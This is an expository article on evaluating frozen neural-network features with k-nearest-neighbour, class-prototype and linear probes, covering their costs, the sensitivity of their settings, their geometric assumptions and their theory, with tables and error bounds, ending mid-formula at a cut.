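# Nearest-neighbour, prototype and linear probes as measures of representation quality, compared with trained classifier accuracy

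## What does it mean to judge a network by a simple readout?

In a neural network that classifies images or text, each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, and the last layer produces scores for the classes. Researchers often want to grade the intermediate numbers separately from the final answer. They usually stop all training, record the numbers that the network computes for a set of labelled examples, and fit a very simple classifier to them. A high score shows that the network has arranged its inputs so that a simple rule can tell the classes apart, but it is less settled what else the score shows.

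The recorded numbers are the network's representation of the input, or its features. Write h(x) for the vector of features that the network computes for an input x. The part of the network that computes h is the encoder. In a standard classifier the rest is a single linear layer, the head, so the class scores are

f(x) = W h(x) + b

where W holds one row of weights per class, b holds one offset per class, and the prediction is the class with the highest score. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, trained on the thousand classes of the ImageNet photo collection, h(x) has 2,048 entries and W is a 1,000 by 2,048 matrix.

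Freezing the encoder fixes every weight inside h, so the features can no longer change. The experimenter then replaces W and b with a probe, which is a new and sometimes simpler classifier. Three kinds are most common. A k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) probe labels an input by a vote among the k labelled training examples whose features are closest to its own. A prototype probe averages the features of each class and gives an input the label of the nearest average. A linear probe trains a new W and b on the frozen features, usually by logistic regression.

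### Compared with what?

A probe score means little without something to hold it against, and "the accuracy of the fully trained classifier" can mean two different things.

One point of comparison is head accuracy, the test accuracy of the network as it stands, with its own W and b. The probe and the head use the same encoder, so comparing them shows whether the head gets as much out of the features as a simple rule could. The probe gap is probe accuracy minus head accuracy on the same test set. If the head scores 76% and a k-NN probe 74%, the gap is −2 points. A positive gap means that the head fails to use some of the class information in the features. A negative gap may mean that the classes have a layout too complicated for the probe, or merely that the probe had too few labelled examples.

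A linear probe on the last features and the network's own head are both linear classifiers on h(x), so the probe could in principle recover the head's W and b. Any gap in accuracy between the two must therefore come from differences in how they were fitted, such as the data, the loss or the amount of regularisation.

The other sense is fine-tuned accuracy. The experimenter attaches a new head and trains all the weights further on the task. This changes h, so comparing the result with a probe's accuracy compares two different encoders. Fine-tuned accuracy measures how good a starting point the original weights were.

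The two can differ widely. In *Colorful Image Colorization* (2016), Zhang, Isola and Efros trained a network to predict the colours of greyscale photographs, a task that needs no human labels. They then tested it on the object classes of PASCAL VOC 2007, a smaller photo collection, and varied how much of the network they trained further. Training the last layer alone amounts to a linear probe. The scores below are mean average precision, where 100 is perfect.

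| Starting weights | Last layer trained | Last three layers trained | All layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 76.8 | 78.9 | 79.9 |
| Colourisation | 52.4 | 61.5 | 65.6 |
| Autoencoder | 24.8 | 16.0 | 53.8 |
| Random | – | – | 53.3 |

Fine-tuning adds 3 points to the network pretrained on labels and 13 to the colourisation network. It more than doubles the score of the autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input. But in the last row, the same architecture reaches 53.3 from random weights, so nearly all of the autoencoder's 53.8 comes from the labelled training rather than its starting weights. (The autoencoder and random figures come from earlier papers, so a half-point difference is weak evidence.) Fine-tuned accuracy should be compared with this baseline, and careful studies still include it. *Physics-Aware Self-Supervised Pretraining on Multi-Domain Raman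 Spectra* (2026) reports a run from scratch alongside its probes and fine-tuned model to isolate what pretraining contributed.

### Why anyone does this

The simplest reason to use a probe is that many encoders have no class head to test. Self-supervised learning trains an encoder on unlabelled data, using a task made from the data itself, such as restoring the colours of a photograph. The resulting network may have many useful features but no output for the class "leopard". Even when a network has a class head, the head covers only the classes it was trained on, while a probe can be used with any classes for which there are labelled examples.

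Researchers also use simple readouts because they take less computation. The encoder is frozen, so its features need computing only once. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, found that they could run about 100 images per second through a trained ResNet-50 but read stored features for about 6,000 per second from disk. At those rates, a pass over ImageNet's 1.28 million training images takes about three and a half minutes with stored features, compared with three and a half hours without them. Fine-tuning can't reuse stored features, because the features change at every step. According to Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning*, the common ImageNet fine-tuning recipe trains the whole network for 50 to 100 passes over the data, and some longer recipes take up to twice as much computation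 as the pretraining they are supposed to evaluate.

Finally, a probe can be applied to the activations h(x) of any layer, whereas the head uses only the features from the last layer.

That last use gave probes their name. Alain and Bengio attached a linear classifier to every layer of supervised image networks and blocked its training signal from reaching the network, so that probing would not change the features being measured. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. In the same year, Zhang, Isola and Efros froze their colourisation network and trained linear classifiers on its convolutional layers to recognise ImageNet classes. Balestriero and colleagues credit that paper and the trio's 2017 paper on split-brain autoencoders with introducing linear evaluation to self-supervised learning, where it became the most popular evaluation protocol.

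In *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance Discrimination*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2018) questioned the linear probe, asking why features learned on one task should be linearly separable (divisible by flat boundaries) for the classes of another, unknown task. Their own method treated each training image as its own class and learned to tell it from all the others. Because this training works directly on the distances between features, they proposed testing by distance too, with a k-NN vote. Their results show that a probe score depends on both the encoder and the probe. Their ResNet-50 reached 46.5% on ImageNet by k-NN and 54.0% with a linear classifier, while features from the third convolutional layer of the split-brain autoencoder scored 8.9% by k-NN and 35.4% with a linear classifier.

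Many papers now report several probes. *Breaking feature collapse in self-supervised time series encoders* (2026), for instance, scores each frozen encoder with k-NN, a linear probe and a test that uses five labelled examples per class. The choice of probe can affect whether one encoder appears better than another. *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) gives ImageNet scores for two encoders, each trained with DINO, a self-supervised method, for 300 passes through the training data. With a linear probe, a small vision transformer and a ResNet-50 are nearly tied, at 75.5% and 75.3%. With k-NN, the transformer leads 72.6% to 69.5%.

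### Equal accuracy is not agreement

A probe can match the head's accuracy without recovering what the head does. Suppose both score 90% on 100 inputs, so each gets ten wrong. They agree on every input if they give the same wrong labels to the same ten, but they disagree on twenty if their errors have no input in common.

If two classifiers have error rates e₁ and e₂, the share of inputs they label differently lies between |e₁ − e₂| and e₁ + e₂ (or 1, if the sum exceeds 1). In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) proved the upper limit and measured how often real networks disagree. They trained the same architecture repeatedly on the same data, so the runs differed only in the randomness of training. ImageNet networks with 76% accuracy disagreed on 15.2% of test images. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, networks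 with 94% accuracy disagreed on 5.7%.

To judge whether 5.7% disagreement is large, it helps to use a rescaling described by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. It subtracts the smallest possible disagreement and divides by the width of the possible range, so that 0 means as little disagreement as the error rates permit and 1 means as much. The ImageNet runs come out at about 0.32 and the CIFAR-10 runs at about 0.47. The CIFAR-10 networks are more accurate and disagree less in absolute terms, but their disagreement is higher within the possible range.

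These were whole networks trained separately. A probe and a head that share an encoder should agree more often, since they use identical features, but confirming this requires counting their disagreements as well as comparing their accuracies. This count matters most when a probe is meant to stand in for the head. If the only aim is to rank encoders, accuracy may be enough.

### Information present and information within reach

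There is an awkward question about the whole exercise. An encoder is normally a fixed function: the same photograph in, the same features out. It cannot add anything about the label that the photograph lacked. Information theory expresses this as the data processing inequality,

I(h(x); y) ≤ I(x; y)

where y is the label and the mutual information I measures how far knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The features hold at most as much about the label as the raw pixels do. So what did the encoder contribute, and what is the probe measuring?

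A simple readout tests how easily the classes can be read from a network's representation. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of the savannah with the same image file printed as pages of hexadecimal code. The printout holds all the information in the picture, including whether there is a lion in it, but only the picture is useful to a person who may need to run. Similarly, deeper layers add no information about the image and may lose some, but they make the classes easier to read off.

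The same inequality led to a dispute in language research. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) notes that the features computed by BERT, a pretrained text encoder, provably contain the same information about any task as the original sentence, though they are much more useful in practice. If probing is supposed to estimate how much information the features contain, the answer is known before the experiment begins. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes this argument but concedes that BERT may make information easier to extract. It objects that nobody had defined "easier" precisely. The number of layers in the probe can't serve as the measure, because a network with one hidden layer can represent any function if it is wide enough. *Conditional probing* (2021) starts from the same inequality but concludes that estimating mutual information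 was never the goal.

I find no way around that second reading, nor does the practice make sense without it.

 

A definition of "easier" was in fact already available. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, begin by fixing a set V of prediction rules that an observer may use. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average penalty, −log of the probability given to the correct label, that any rule in V achieves when it sees X, and let H_V(Y) be the lowest penalty without seeing X. The usable information is the difference:

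I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information and the inequality holds. If V is smaller, processing can create usable information. For example, decrypting a message adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it lets someone who couldn't read the encrypted text tell what the message is about. For a linear probe, V is the set of linear classifiers, and logistic regression searches that set for the classifier with the lowest penalty. The readout has to be simple because, with an unlimited probe and unlimited labels, the score would depend only on what information the features retain, and raw pixels would score at least as well as any encoder's features.

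Scarce labels have a similar effect to a restricted set of rules. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove that no processing helps the best possible classifier, and then show how much it can help a nearest-class-mean rule that has to estimate the means from examples. Their two classes are round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ with spread σ. With S = ‖μ‖²/σ² and N labelled examples per class, the error is approximately

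Q( √S / √(1 + (1 + d/2S)/N + d/(4SN²)) )

where Q(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds t. Now project the data down to k dimensions in a way that keeps the class means equally far apart. The formula stays the same with k in place of d, so the error falls. Take S = 4 and ten examples per class: in 1,000 dimensions the rule errs about 30% of the time, and after projection to 100 dimensions about 10%. The best possible classifier errs 2.3% of the time. The projection added no information about the labels, and the experimenter can learn it from unlabelled data alone, much as a self-supervised encoder learns its features.

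A low probe score is therefore ambiguous. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, the information may be absent, or the probe may be too weak to extract it. A high score does not show that the network uses the information, because a feature can be perfectly readable even if no later layer draws on it. *Use and usability* (2026) separates four things that people mean when they call an internal state a representation: it carries information, the information is useful for some goal, its format is usable, and the system actually uses it. Probe accuracy is evidence about the information and its format.

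## How are nearest-neighbour, prototype and linear probes run?

All three probes start from the same features. The experimenter stores them in an N × d table, with one row per labelled training image, and keeps the N labels. Test images later go through the encoder that produced the features.

With a vision transformer, experimenters must first choose which vectors to use as h(x). The network cuts the image into square patches and computes a vector for each, plus one extra vector, the class token, that gathers information from the whole image. Some experimenters use the last layer's class token, some add the average of the patch vectors, and some join the class tokens of the last four layers end to end. In ViT-B, a common size, one class token has 768 entries and four have 3,072. Two linear-probe scores for the same network may therefore be based on different features.

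### k-nearest neighbours

The usual version compares directions rather than distances:

1. Divide every stored feature vector by its length, so that all of them have length 1.
2. Do the same to the features of the test image.
3. Take the dot product of the test vector with each stored vector. This is their cosine similarity s, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.
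4. Keep the k stored vectors with the highest s.
5. Add up the votes of these k neighbours and output the class with the largest total.

In a plain vote each neighbour counts once. Wu and colleagues gave closer neighbours more weight, so that the total for class c is

w_c = Σ exp(s_i / 0.07)

summed over those of the k neighbours that belong to class c, with k = 200. The 0.07 is a temperature, and they used the same value when training the encoder. A neighbour with similarity 0.9 gets about 4 times the weight of one at 0.8 and 73 times the weight of one at 0.6. So although 200 images vote, the closest few usually decide the outcome. Balestriero and colleagues report that weighted voting is usually more accurate than a plain vote, at the price of one more setting.

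Later groups chose a smaller k. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), which introduced DINO, found that 20 neighbours worked best in most runs. *Weighted Ensemble Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) tried 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the best was always 10 or 20.

A k-NN probe has no parameters to train, but it has to store the features of every training image. Wu and colleagues used only 128 features per image, and ImageNet's 1.28 million training images took up about 600 MB. Comparing one test image with all of them took 20 milliseconds on a single graphics card, or about 17 minutes for the 50,000 validation images. With 768 features per image, the same training images would take up 3.9 GB.

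### Class means

The prototype probe replaces the stored training set with one vector per class. For a class with n_c training examples, average their features:

μ_c = (1/n_c) Σ h(x_i)

The prototype probe assigns a test image to the class whose mean μ_c is nearest to the image's features h(x), measured by ‖h(x) − μ_c‖². The cosine version scales the features to length 1, averages them within each class, scales the averages to length 1, and chooses the class whose average has the largest dot product with the test image's features.

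The Euclidean version is a linear classifier in disguise. Expanding the square gives ‖h(x)‖² − 2μ_c·h(x) + ‖μ_c‖², and the first term is the same for every class. So the nearest mean is also the class with the largest value of

μ_c·h(x) − ½‖μ_c‖²

This has the same form as the network's head, with μ_c as a row of W and −½‖μ_c‖² as the offset, but the weights come directly from averages, so there is no optimiser or learning rate. The experimenter chooses only the distance and how to scale the features.

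The prototype probe is popular when labels are scarce because a class mean can be estimated from few examples. In the few-shot version, the experimenter draws a few labelled images per class, often one or five, computes the class means from those alone, and uses them to classify the test images. The means depend on which images are drawn, so the experimenter repeats this with many random draws and reports the average accuracy. If the features within a class have total variance V, the squared distance between the mean of n examples and the true class mean is V/n on average, so using five examples instead of one cuts the squared error to a fifth.

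With one example per class, the mean is that example, so the prototype probe becomes a k-NN probe with k = 1. *Masked Swingers* (2026) uses a rule of this kind on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, with cosine similarity and no tuning. The usual alternative is to fit a small logistic regression to the same few examples, as *Weighted Ensemble Self-Supervised Learning* does.

### A linear layer

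A linear probe turns its scores, W h(x) + b, into probabilities with the softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum. The experimenter then looks for the W and b that minimise

L(W, b) = −(1/N) Σ log p(y_i | x_i) + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the cross-entropy, the average penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. The second discourages large weights.

For 1,000 classes and 768 features, the probe has 769,000 free parameters (768,000 in W and 1,000 in b), under 1% of the 85 million in ViT-B/16. Joining four class tokens raises the count to 3,073,000.

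This loss is convex, so every local minimum is also a global minimum, and any good optimiser that runs for long enough will reach the same lowest loss. In practice the choice of optimiser still matters because people stop early.

L-BFGS uses the whole training set at every step and estimates the curvature of the loss from its last few gradients. It tends to get close to the minimum with little tuning. In *IConE*, Almpanakis and Kreshuk (2026) ran the scikit-learn version for up to 1,000 iterations with its default penalty. The method works best on stored features, because it needs the loss function to stay the same between steps.

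Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes many quick steps, each on a small batch of images. It can handle large datasets and lets the experimenter randomly crop and flip the training images on every pass. But random crops change the features, so they can't be computed once and stored. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* gives a speed of 312 images per second for ViT-B/16 on one V100 graphics card. At that speed, 100 passes over ImageNet take almost five days. *Clustering Properties of Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) drops this augmentation on the small CIFAR datasets and fits its probe in under a minute, compared with tens of minutes for a standard protocol.

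SGD also needs a learning rate, η, which sets the size of each step, and the right value depends on the scale of the features. One step changes W in proportion to ηh(x). The scores are computed by multiplying W by h(x), so they change in proportion to η‖h(x)‖². Doubling all the features therefore has the same effect as quadrupling the learning rate. A rate that suits one encoder may be far too high or too low for another whose features are merely larger or smaller.

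Standardisation removes much of this problem. The experimenter subtracts each feature's training-set mean and divides by its training-set standard deviation, then standardises the test features with the same values. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) does this so that it can use one learning rate, 0.005, for every model.

A linear probe needs the penalty λ more on small datasets than on large ones. *Learning Vision from Models Rivals Learning Vision from Data* (2023) sets λ to zero on ImageNet because others have generally found the penalty harmful. Balestriero and colleagues show training curves consistent with this choice, in which a linear probe on ImageNet never overfits, even after 100 passes. With only a few hundred images and 768 features, however, a linear classifier can usually get every training label right. Once it does, doubling W always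 lowers the cross-entropy, so without a penalty the loss has no minimum and the result depends on when the experimenter stops training. Almpanakis and Kreshuk, whose two-dimensional training sets had at most 5,000 images, kept the penalty.

An online probe skips the separate training stage. The experimenter attaches the linear layer to the encoder at the start of pretraining and updates it on every batch, blocking its gradient from reaching the encoder, as Alain and Bengio did. Pretraining already computes the features at each step, so the probe adds almost no computation. In the same curves, online and offline linear probes ended up close together for a ResNet-50 trained with the self-supervised method SimCLR. But Balestriero and colleagues warn that online scores can mislead, since the probe is learning from features that keep changing. Online scores are best for monitoring a run in progress.

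### What each probe costs

The table takes ImageNet with 768 features, stored as four-byte numbers. It leaves out the encoder's own running time.

| | k-NN | Prototype | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the labels | Nothing | 1,000 class means | W and b |
| Numbers kept | About 980 million | 768,000 | 769,000 |
| Memory | 3.9 GB | 3 MB | 3 MB |
| Multiplications per test image | About 980 million | About 768,000 | About 768,000 |
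| Passes over the training features | One, to store them | One, to average them | Often 10 to 100 |
| Main settings | k, similarity measure, temperature, scaling | Distance, scaling | Optimiser, learning rate, length of training, penalty, scaling, augmentation |

### How much do the settings matter?

The learning rate is the main difficulty in running linear probes. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* found that accuracy varies widely with the learning rate, so it reports k-NN as well. *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* follows it for the same reason.

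No single learning rate works everywhere. *Clustering Properties of Self-Supervised Learning* found that the best value changed with the pretraining data, the encoder and the batch size. When it applied its own quick protocol to encoders released by another group, their accuracy fell noticeably, so it reported the official scores instead. *Evaluating General Purpose Vision Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) tested several sizes of DINOv2, the successor to DINO, and found that the larger ones usually did better with lower rates. The range of rates searched also differs between papers. *SINDER* (2024) tried ten rates between 0.00001 and 0.1 for its linear probe, while *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) tried five base rates between 0.15 and 2. These ranges don't overlap, although both papers trained for ten passes over the same ImageNet classes.

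The common remedy is to try many settings and report the best. *DINOv2* (2023) trains 52 linear classifiers, one for each combination of 13 learning rates, two options for the number of layers and two for patch averaging. It runs the encoder once per batch and feeds the output to all 52, so each classifier adds only a matrix multiplication. Because the sweep also varies the features, the reported score reflects the best choice of layers and patch averaging as well as the best learning rate.

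A more thorough search can also produce a higher score than the published one. *CanViT* (2026) trained new linear probes for five frozen models from the DINOv3 family, storing the features so that it could search widely. All five matched or beat the best accuracy that DINOv3's developers had reported on ImageNet-ReaL, a relabelled version of the ImageNet validation set. A published linear-probe score is therefore best read as a lower bound on the accuracy a linear classifier can reach using the encoder's features.

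Arteaga, Aasan and colleagues (2025) ran into the problem with their own encoders in *Why Prototypes Collapse*. They use "prototypes" to mean anchor vectors, not class means. DINO and related methods learn thousands of these anchors during pretraining, without labels, and train the encoder to match different crops of an image to the same anchors. Many anchors end up nearly identical. In one DINO network, only 908 of 60,000 were distinct. Arteaga and colleagues prevent this by updating the anchors in a separate clustering step, called decoupling, which they add to an existing method, CARP.

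They scored their new encoders with DINO's linear protocol and got substantially lower results than the k-NN scores had suggested. They suspect that DINO's settings suit encoders whose anchors have collapsed. They note that groups whose encoders have more varied anchors try many more configurations, from 30 for the CAPI method to over 100 for DINOv2. (DINOv2's own appendix lists the 52 above.) They adopted CAPI's lighter search without further tuning and recommended judging their encoders mainly by k-NN.

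That recommendation affects which method scores higher. When a small vision transformer is pretrained for 800 passes, CARP with decoupling has higher k-NN accuracy than DINO (75.3% vs. 74.5%) but lower linear-probe accuracy (76.4% vs. 77.0%).

Their explanation is plausible but untested, and DINOv2 is an awkward example because, by their own count, 98% of the anchors it uses for whole images had collapsed too. Their training curves are a better hint. They fitted the linear probes for those curves with L-BFGS, which leaves much less to tune, and CARP with decoupling finished ahead of both DINO and plain CARP. But those encoders had only 100 passes of pretraining, so the comparison isn't clean. Fitting L-BFGS probes to the 800-pass encoders would show whether the features or the settings were the problem.

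### k-NN has settings too

Researchers running a k-NN probe have to choose k, the similarity measure, the temperature and the feature scaling, even if they fix these in advance. k-NN is favoured because it has little to tune, but *Masked Swingers* tests at least 144 configurations, more than DINOv2 uses for its linear probe. It standardises each feature, scales the vectors to length 1, and tries each of 12 values of k with each of 12 temperatures, extending the grid if the best combination lies at its edge.

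The temperatures in that grid range from 0.005 to 0.5. At 0.005, a neighbour with similarity 0.9 gets almost 500 million times the weight of one with similarity 0.8, so the nearest image alone determines the predicted class. At 0.5, it gets only 1.2 times the weight, so the vote is nearly unweighted.

Almpanakis and Kreshuk show that k by itself can reorder methods. They pretrained encoders on six sets of three-dimensional medical scans and reported k-NN accuracy, averaged equally over classes, for three values of k. These are the scores of three of the methods they compared:

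| Method and pretraining batch size | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, batches of 4 | 55.8 | 54.6 | 50.5 |
| DIET, batches of 4 | 55.6 | 55.6 | 54.7 |
| BYOL, batches of 16 | 58.1 | 56.3 | 49.7 |

DINO is level with DIET at k = 1 and 4 points behind at k = 20. BYOL loses more than 8 points between k = 1 and k = 20. Small datasets probably explain much of this, because when a class has few examples, many of the 20 neighbours must come from other classes. Several groups have found 10 or 20 neighbours a safe choice on ImageNet, which has about 1,300 images per class.

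k-NN keeps one real advantage. A single search for the 200 nearest neighbours is enough to score every smaller k and every temperature, so the experimenter can cover the whole range and publish it. With SGD, each new learning rate needs another classifier, and the best rate may lie outside the range that anyone tried.

Both probes can overstate accuracy when the experimenter chooses settings on the same images used for the final score. *DINOv2* reports the highest accuracy on the validation set and calls this common practice. *SINDER* does the same for both its k-NN and its linear probe, and *Masked Swingers* selects k and the temperature on the images it uses for the final score. The highest score is partly luck, because at 77% accuracy on 50,000 images, chance alone moves a score by about 0.2 percentage points. If 52 settings were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score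 would be about 0.4 points too high. The same calculation gives about 4 points for a test set of 500 images. Real probes on one encoder make many of the same errors, so the true figures are smaller.

The remedy is to choose the settings on one set of labelled images and compute the score on another. *A generalizable 3D framework and model for self-supervised learning in medical imaging* (2025) picks settings from DINOv2's grid on validation scans and reports accuracy on separate test scans. In *When Softmax Fails at the Top*, Erol, Evren and colleagues (2026) hold out 20% of the labelled training images to choose the settings and use the other 80% to train the linear probe or fill the k-NN store.

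## What shape of features does each probe need, and when do the three disagree?

Some disagreements between probes come from their settings. Others would remain even with perfect tuning, because each probe needs a different arrangement of features. k-NN needs each point's nearest neighbours to be mostly from its own class. Prototypes need each point to lie closer to its own class mean than to any other. A linear probe needs classes that flat boundaries can separate, wherever the class means lie.

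All three probes can classify every point correctly when each class forms a tight cluster far from the others, though real features rarely do. Suppose each class fits inside a ball of radius r around its mean. If the means are more than 2r apart, the prototype probe makes no errors, and neither does some linear classifier, since the prototype rule is itself linear. If the means are more than 4r apart, k-NN also makes no errors, provided k is no larger than the number of labelled examples per class, because two points of one class are at most 2r apart and points of different classes are further apart than that.

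### k-NN and pure neighbourhoods

A plain k-NN vote is correct when the right class has more of the k nearest labelled examples than any other class. The overall shape of the class doesn't matter, so it can be curved or split into ten separate pieces, as long as each piece has enough labelled examples to win the vote locally.

With unlimited examples, even one neighbour does surprisingly well. Take a point in feature space where a share p of inputs belong to class A and the rest to class B. The best possible classifier picks the commoner class and errs with probability r = min(p, 1 − p). The nearest labelled example lies almost exactly at the same point, so its label is another draw with the same odds. The two labels differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which equals 2r(1 − r) and is less than twice r. Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, proved the general version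 for C classes:

R* ≤ R_NN ≤ R* (2 − C/(C−1) · R*)

Here R* is the lowest error any classifier could reach from these features, and R_NN is the error of the single nearest neighbour as the number of examples goes to infinity. If R* is 10%, R_NN is at most 18% with two classes and 19% with a thousand.

In high dimensions, adding examples brings the nearest neighbour closer only slowly. If N examples fill a d-dimensional region evenly, the distance to the nearest one shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many examples. If ImageNet's 1.28 million training images were spread evenly through a ten-dimensional cube, a smaller cube holding one image on average would have edges 24% as long as the whole cube's. In 100 dimensions the edges would be 87% as long, so the "nearest" neighbour is hardly local at all. k-NN works on real features because they lie close to surfaces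 with far fewer dimensions than the vectors have entries, rather than filling the space evenly, and good encoders place similar images close together on those surfaces.

### Prototypes and round clusters

The prototype rule is linear, as the previous section showed. Its boundary between two classes is the flat surface halfway between their means, at right angles to the line joining them. The boundary depends only on the means, so it stays where it is even if one class is much wider than the other, or both are stretched in the same slanting direction.

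Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) shows what the rule takes for granted. LDA treats each class as a Gaussian cloud with its own mean μ_c and frequency π_c, and gives all classes the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how far the clouds spread in each direction. The most probable class is then the one with the largest value of

μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ h − ½ μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_c + log π_c

LDA picks the same class as the prototype rule when the clouds are round (Σ = σ²I) and the classes are equally common. Otherwise, LDA is equivalent to rescaling the features so that the clouds become round, called whitening, and then applying the prototype rule with an adjustment for class frequency. The prototype rule is therefore the best possible classifier for equally common, round Gaussian clouds of equal size. It can also do well on other shapes, but this is not guaranteed.

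### How far apart must the means be?

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, measure the compactness of two classes with the class-distance normalised variance (CDNV):

V = (Var₁ + Var₂) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²)

Var_c is the average squared distance of class c's features from their mean. V is small when the clusters are tight compared with the gap between them.

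A bound on the prototype error follows in a few lines. Let Δ = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖. The rule mislabels a point of class 1 only if the point has strayed at least Δ/2 from μ₁ in the direction of μ₂. Write s² for the variance of class 1 along that direction. Chebyshev's inequality says that a quantity strays at least t from its mean with probability at most its variance divided by t², so

error on class 1 ≤ s² / (Δ/2)² = 4s²/Δ² ≤ 4Var₁/Δ²

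The last step holds because the variance along one direction can't exceed the total over all directions. Averaging over two equally common classes gives an error of at most 4V. If the clusters are round in d dimensions, s² is Var₁/d, and the bound drops to 4V/d.

This assumes the experimenter knows the true means. Galanti and colleagues prove a limit for C classes when each mean is estimated from n examples per class. The limit is 16(C − 1)V(1 + 1/n) in general and 16(C − 1)V(1/d + 1/n) for round clusters.

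These limits hold for clusters of any distribution, and they pay for it by being very loose. For two round Gaussian clouds with spread σ in every direction, the exact error is

Φ(−Δ/2σ)

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t. At a separation of 4σ this is Φ(−2), or about 2.3%. The Chebyshev limit for round clusters is 25%. The general limit, 4V, works out at d/4, which says nothing once there are four or more features. The looseness comes from V itself, which adds up the variance in every direction although only the variance along the line between the means can cause an error.

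V can be positive even when the prototype classifier makes no errors. Galanti, György and Hutter (2022), in *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers*, give the example of two classes spread evenly over discs of radius R/2, centred at (−R, 0) and (R, 0). Neither disc touches the line halfway between the centres, so every point is classified correctly, yet V is 1/32. They also point out a worse problem with their earlier argument. If new classes come from an unlimited supply, some pairs will have means that almost coincide, and the average V over pairs can be infinite even when the average error is tiny. Their newer bounds avoid this problem, but they describe these bounds as typically loose and offer them as a proof of concept.

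V is more useful as a measurement than as a guarantee. In 2021, Galanti and colleagues trained image classifiers on between 5 and 60 classes and then tested them on classes they had never seen. Training on more classes lowered V on the new classes and raised accuracy from five labelled examples per class. They measured that accuracy with a regularised linear readout, so the result supports the prototype theory only indirectly. During training, V also fell on the classes the network was learning, which is one part of neural collapse.

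### Prototypes from a few examples

With few labels, the estimated means are inaccurate, and the errors depend on more than V. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, worked out which features of the geometry matter. They wanted to explain how people and animals learn a new category from one or a few examples, and they tested the theory on neural networks and on recordings from macaque visual cortex.

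The derivation starts from the margin by which a test vector h from class a is closer to its own prototype m_a than to the rival m_b:

g = ½(‖h − m_b‖² − ‖h − m_a‖²)

The label is wrong when g is negative. If g is roughly normal, the error is Φ(−SNR), where the signal-to-noise ratio SNR is the mean of g divided by its standard deviation. With m examples per class, and in the form that *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* uses,

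SNR = ½ (S + B/m) / √( (1/D + N_b + N_ab)/m + N_a )

Write R_a² and R_b² for the total variances of the two classes. The terms are as follows.

| Term | Meaning | Effect on class a's error |
|---|---|---|
| S, signal | Squared distance between the means, divided by R_a² | More signal, fewer errors |
| B, bias | R_b²/R_a² − 1 | Fewer errors on the tighter class, more on the wider one |
| D, dimensionality | Effective number of directions in which class a varies | More directions, fewer errors |
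| N_a, N_b | Spread of each class along the line between the means | More spread, more errors |
| N_ab | Overlap between the directions in which the two classes vary | More overlap, more errors |

The signal is the reciprocal of a one-sided CDNV, Var_a/‖μ_a − μ_b‖². The other terms capture information that V omits. As m grows, the terms divided by m shrink toward zero, leaving only S and N_a, so with many labels the error depends on the distance between the means and the spread along the direction between them.

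The dimensionality term implies that a class is easier to classify when it varies in more directions. A test vector deviates from its class mean, and so does a prototype averaged from a few examples. Errors come partly from chance alignment between those two deviations. In a space with many directions, two random deviations are almost at right angles, so chance alignment causes few errors.

For round clusters with S = 0.2 and five examples per class, the formula gives an error of about 35% when the variance is spread over 10 directions and about 11% when the same total variance is spread over 100.

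Extra dimensions help in the example above, but Turgeman and Tirer's prototypes improved when they projected the data from 1,000 dimensions down to 100. The formulas behind the two results agree. For round clusters of equal size, the signal-to-noise formula reduces to Turgeman and Tirer's, apart from one small term in 1/m². The results differ because the examples hold different things fixed. In the example above, the total variance stays the same, so extra dimensions help by spreading it out. In Turgeman and Tirer's, each extra dimension adds its own noise, which hurts because the total variance grows and the signal shrinks.

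Two systems can also reach high accuracy for different reasons, which a prototype score alone would not show. In the preprint of their paper on human visual cortex, St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024) estimated these terms from a large set of brain scans and from the layers of neural networks. Differences in few-shot accuracy came mainly from the distance between class means across brain regions, but mainly from dimensionality across most network layers.

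### Linear probes and separating hyperplanes

A linear classifier can separate two sets of points without error if and only if their convex hulls don't meet. The convex hull is the region inside a rubber sheet stretched tightly around the points. Any layout that prototypes classify without error meets this condition. Many other layouts do too, because a linear classifier's boundary can have any angle and position, whereas the prototype boundary has to be equally far from both means.

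That freedom has a cost when labels are few. Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities with Applications in Pattern Recognition*, counted the ways of dividing N points into two classes that a hyperplane can reproduce. For points in d dimensions with no special alignment, the number is

2 × [ C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d) ]

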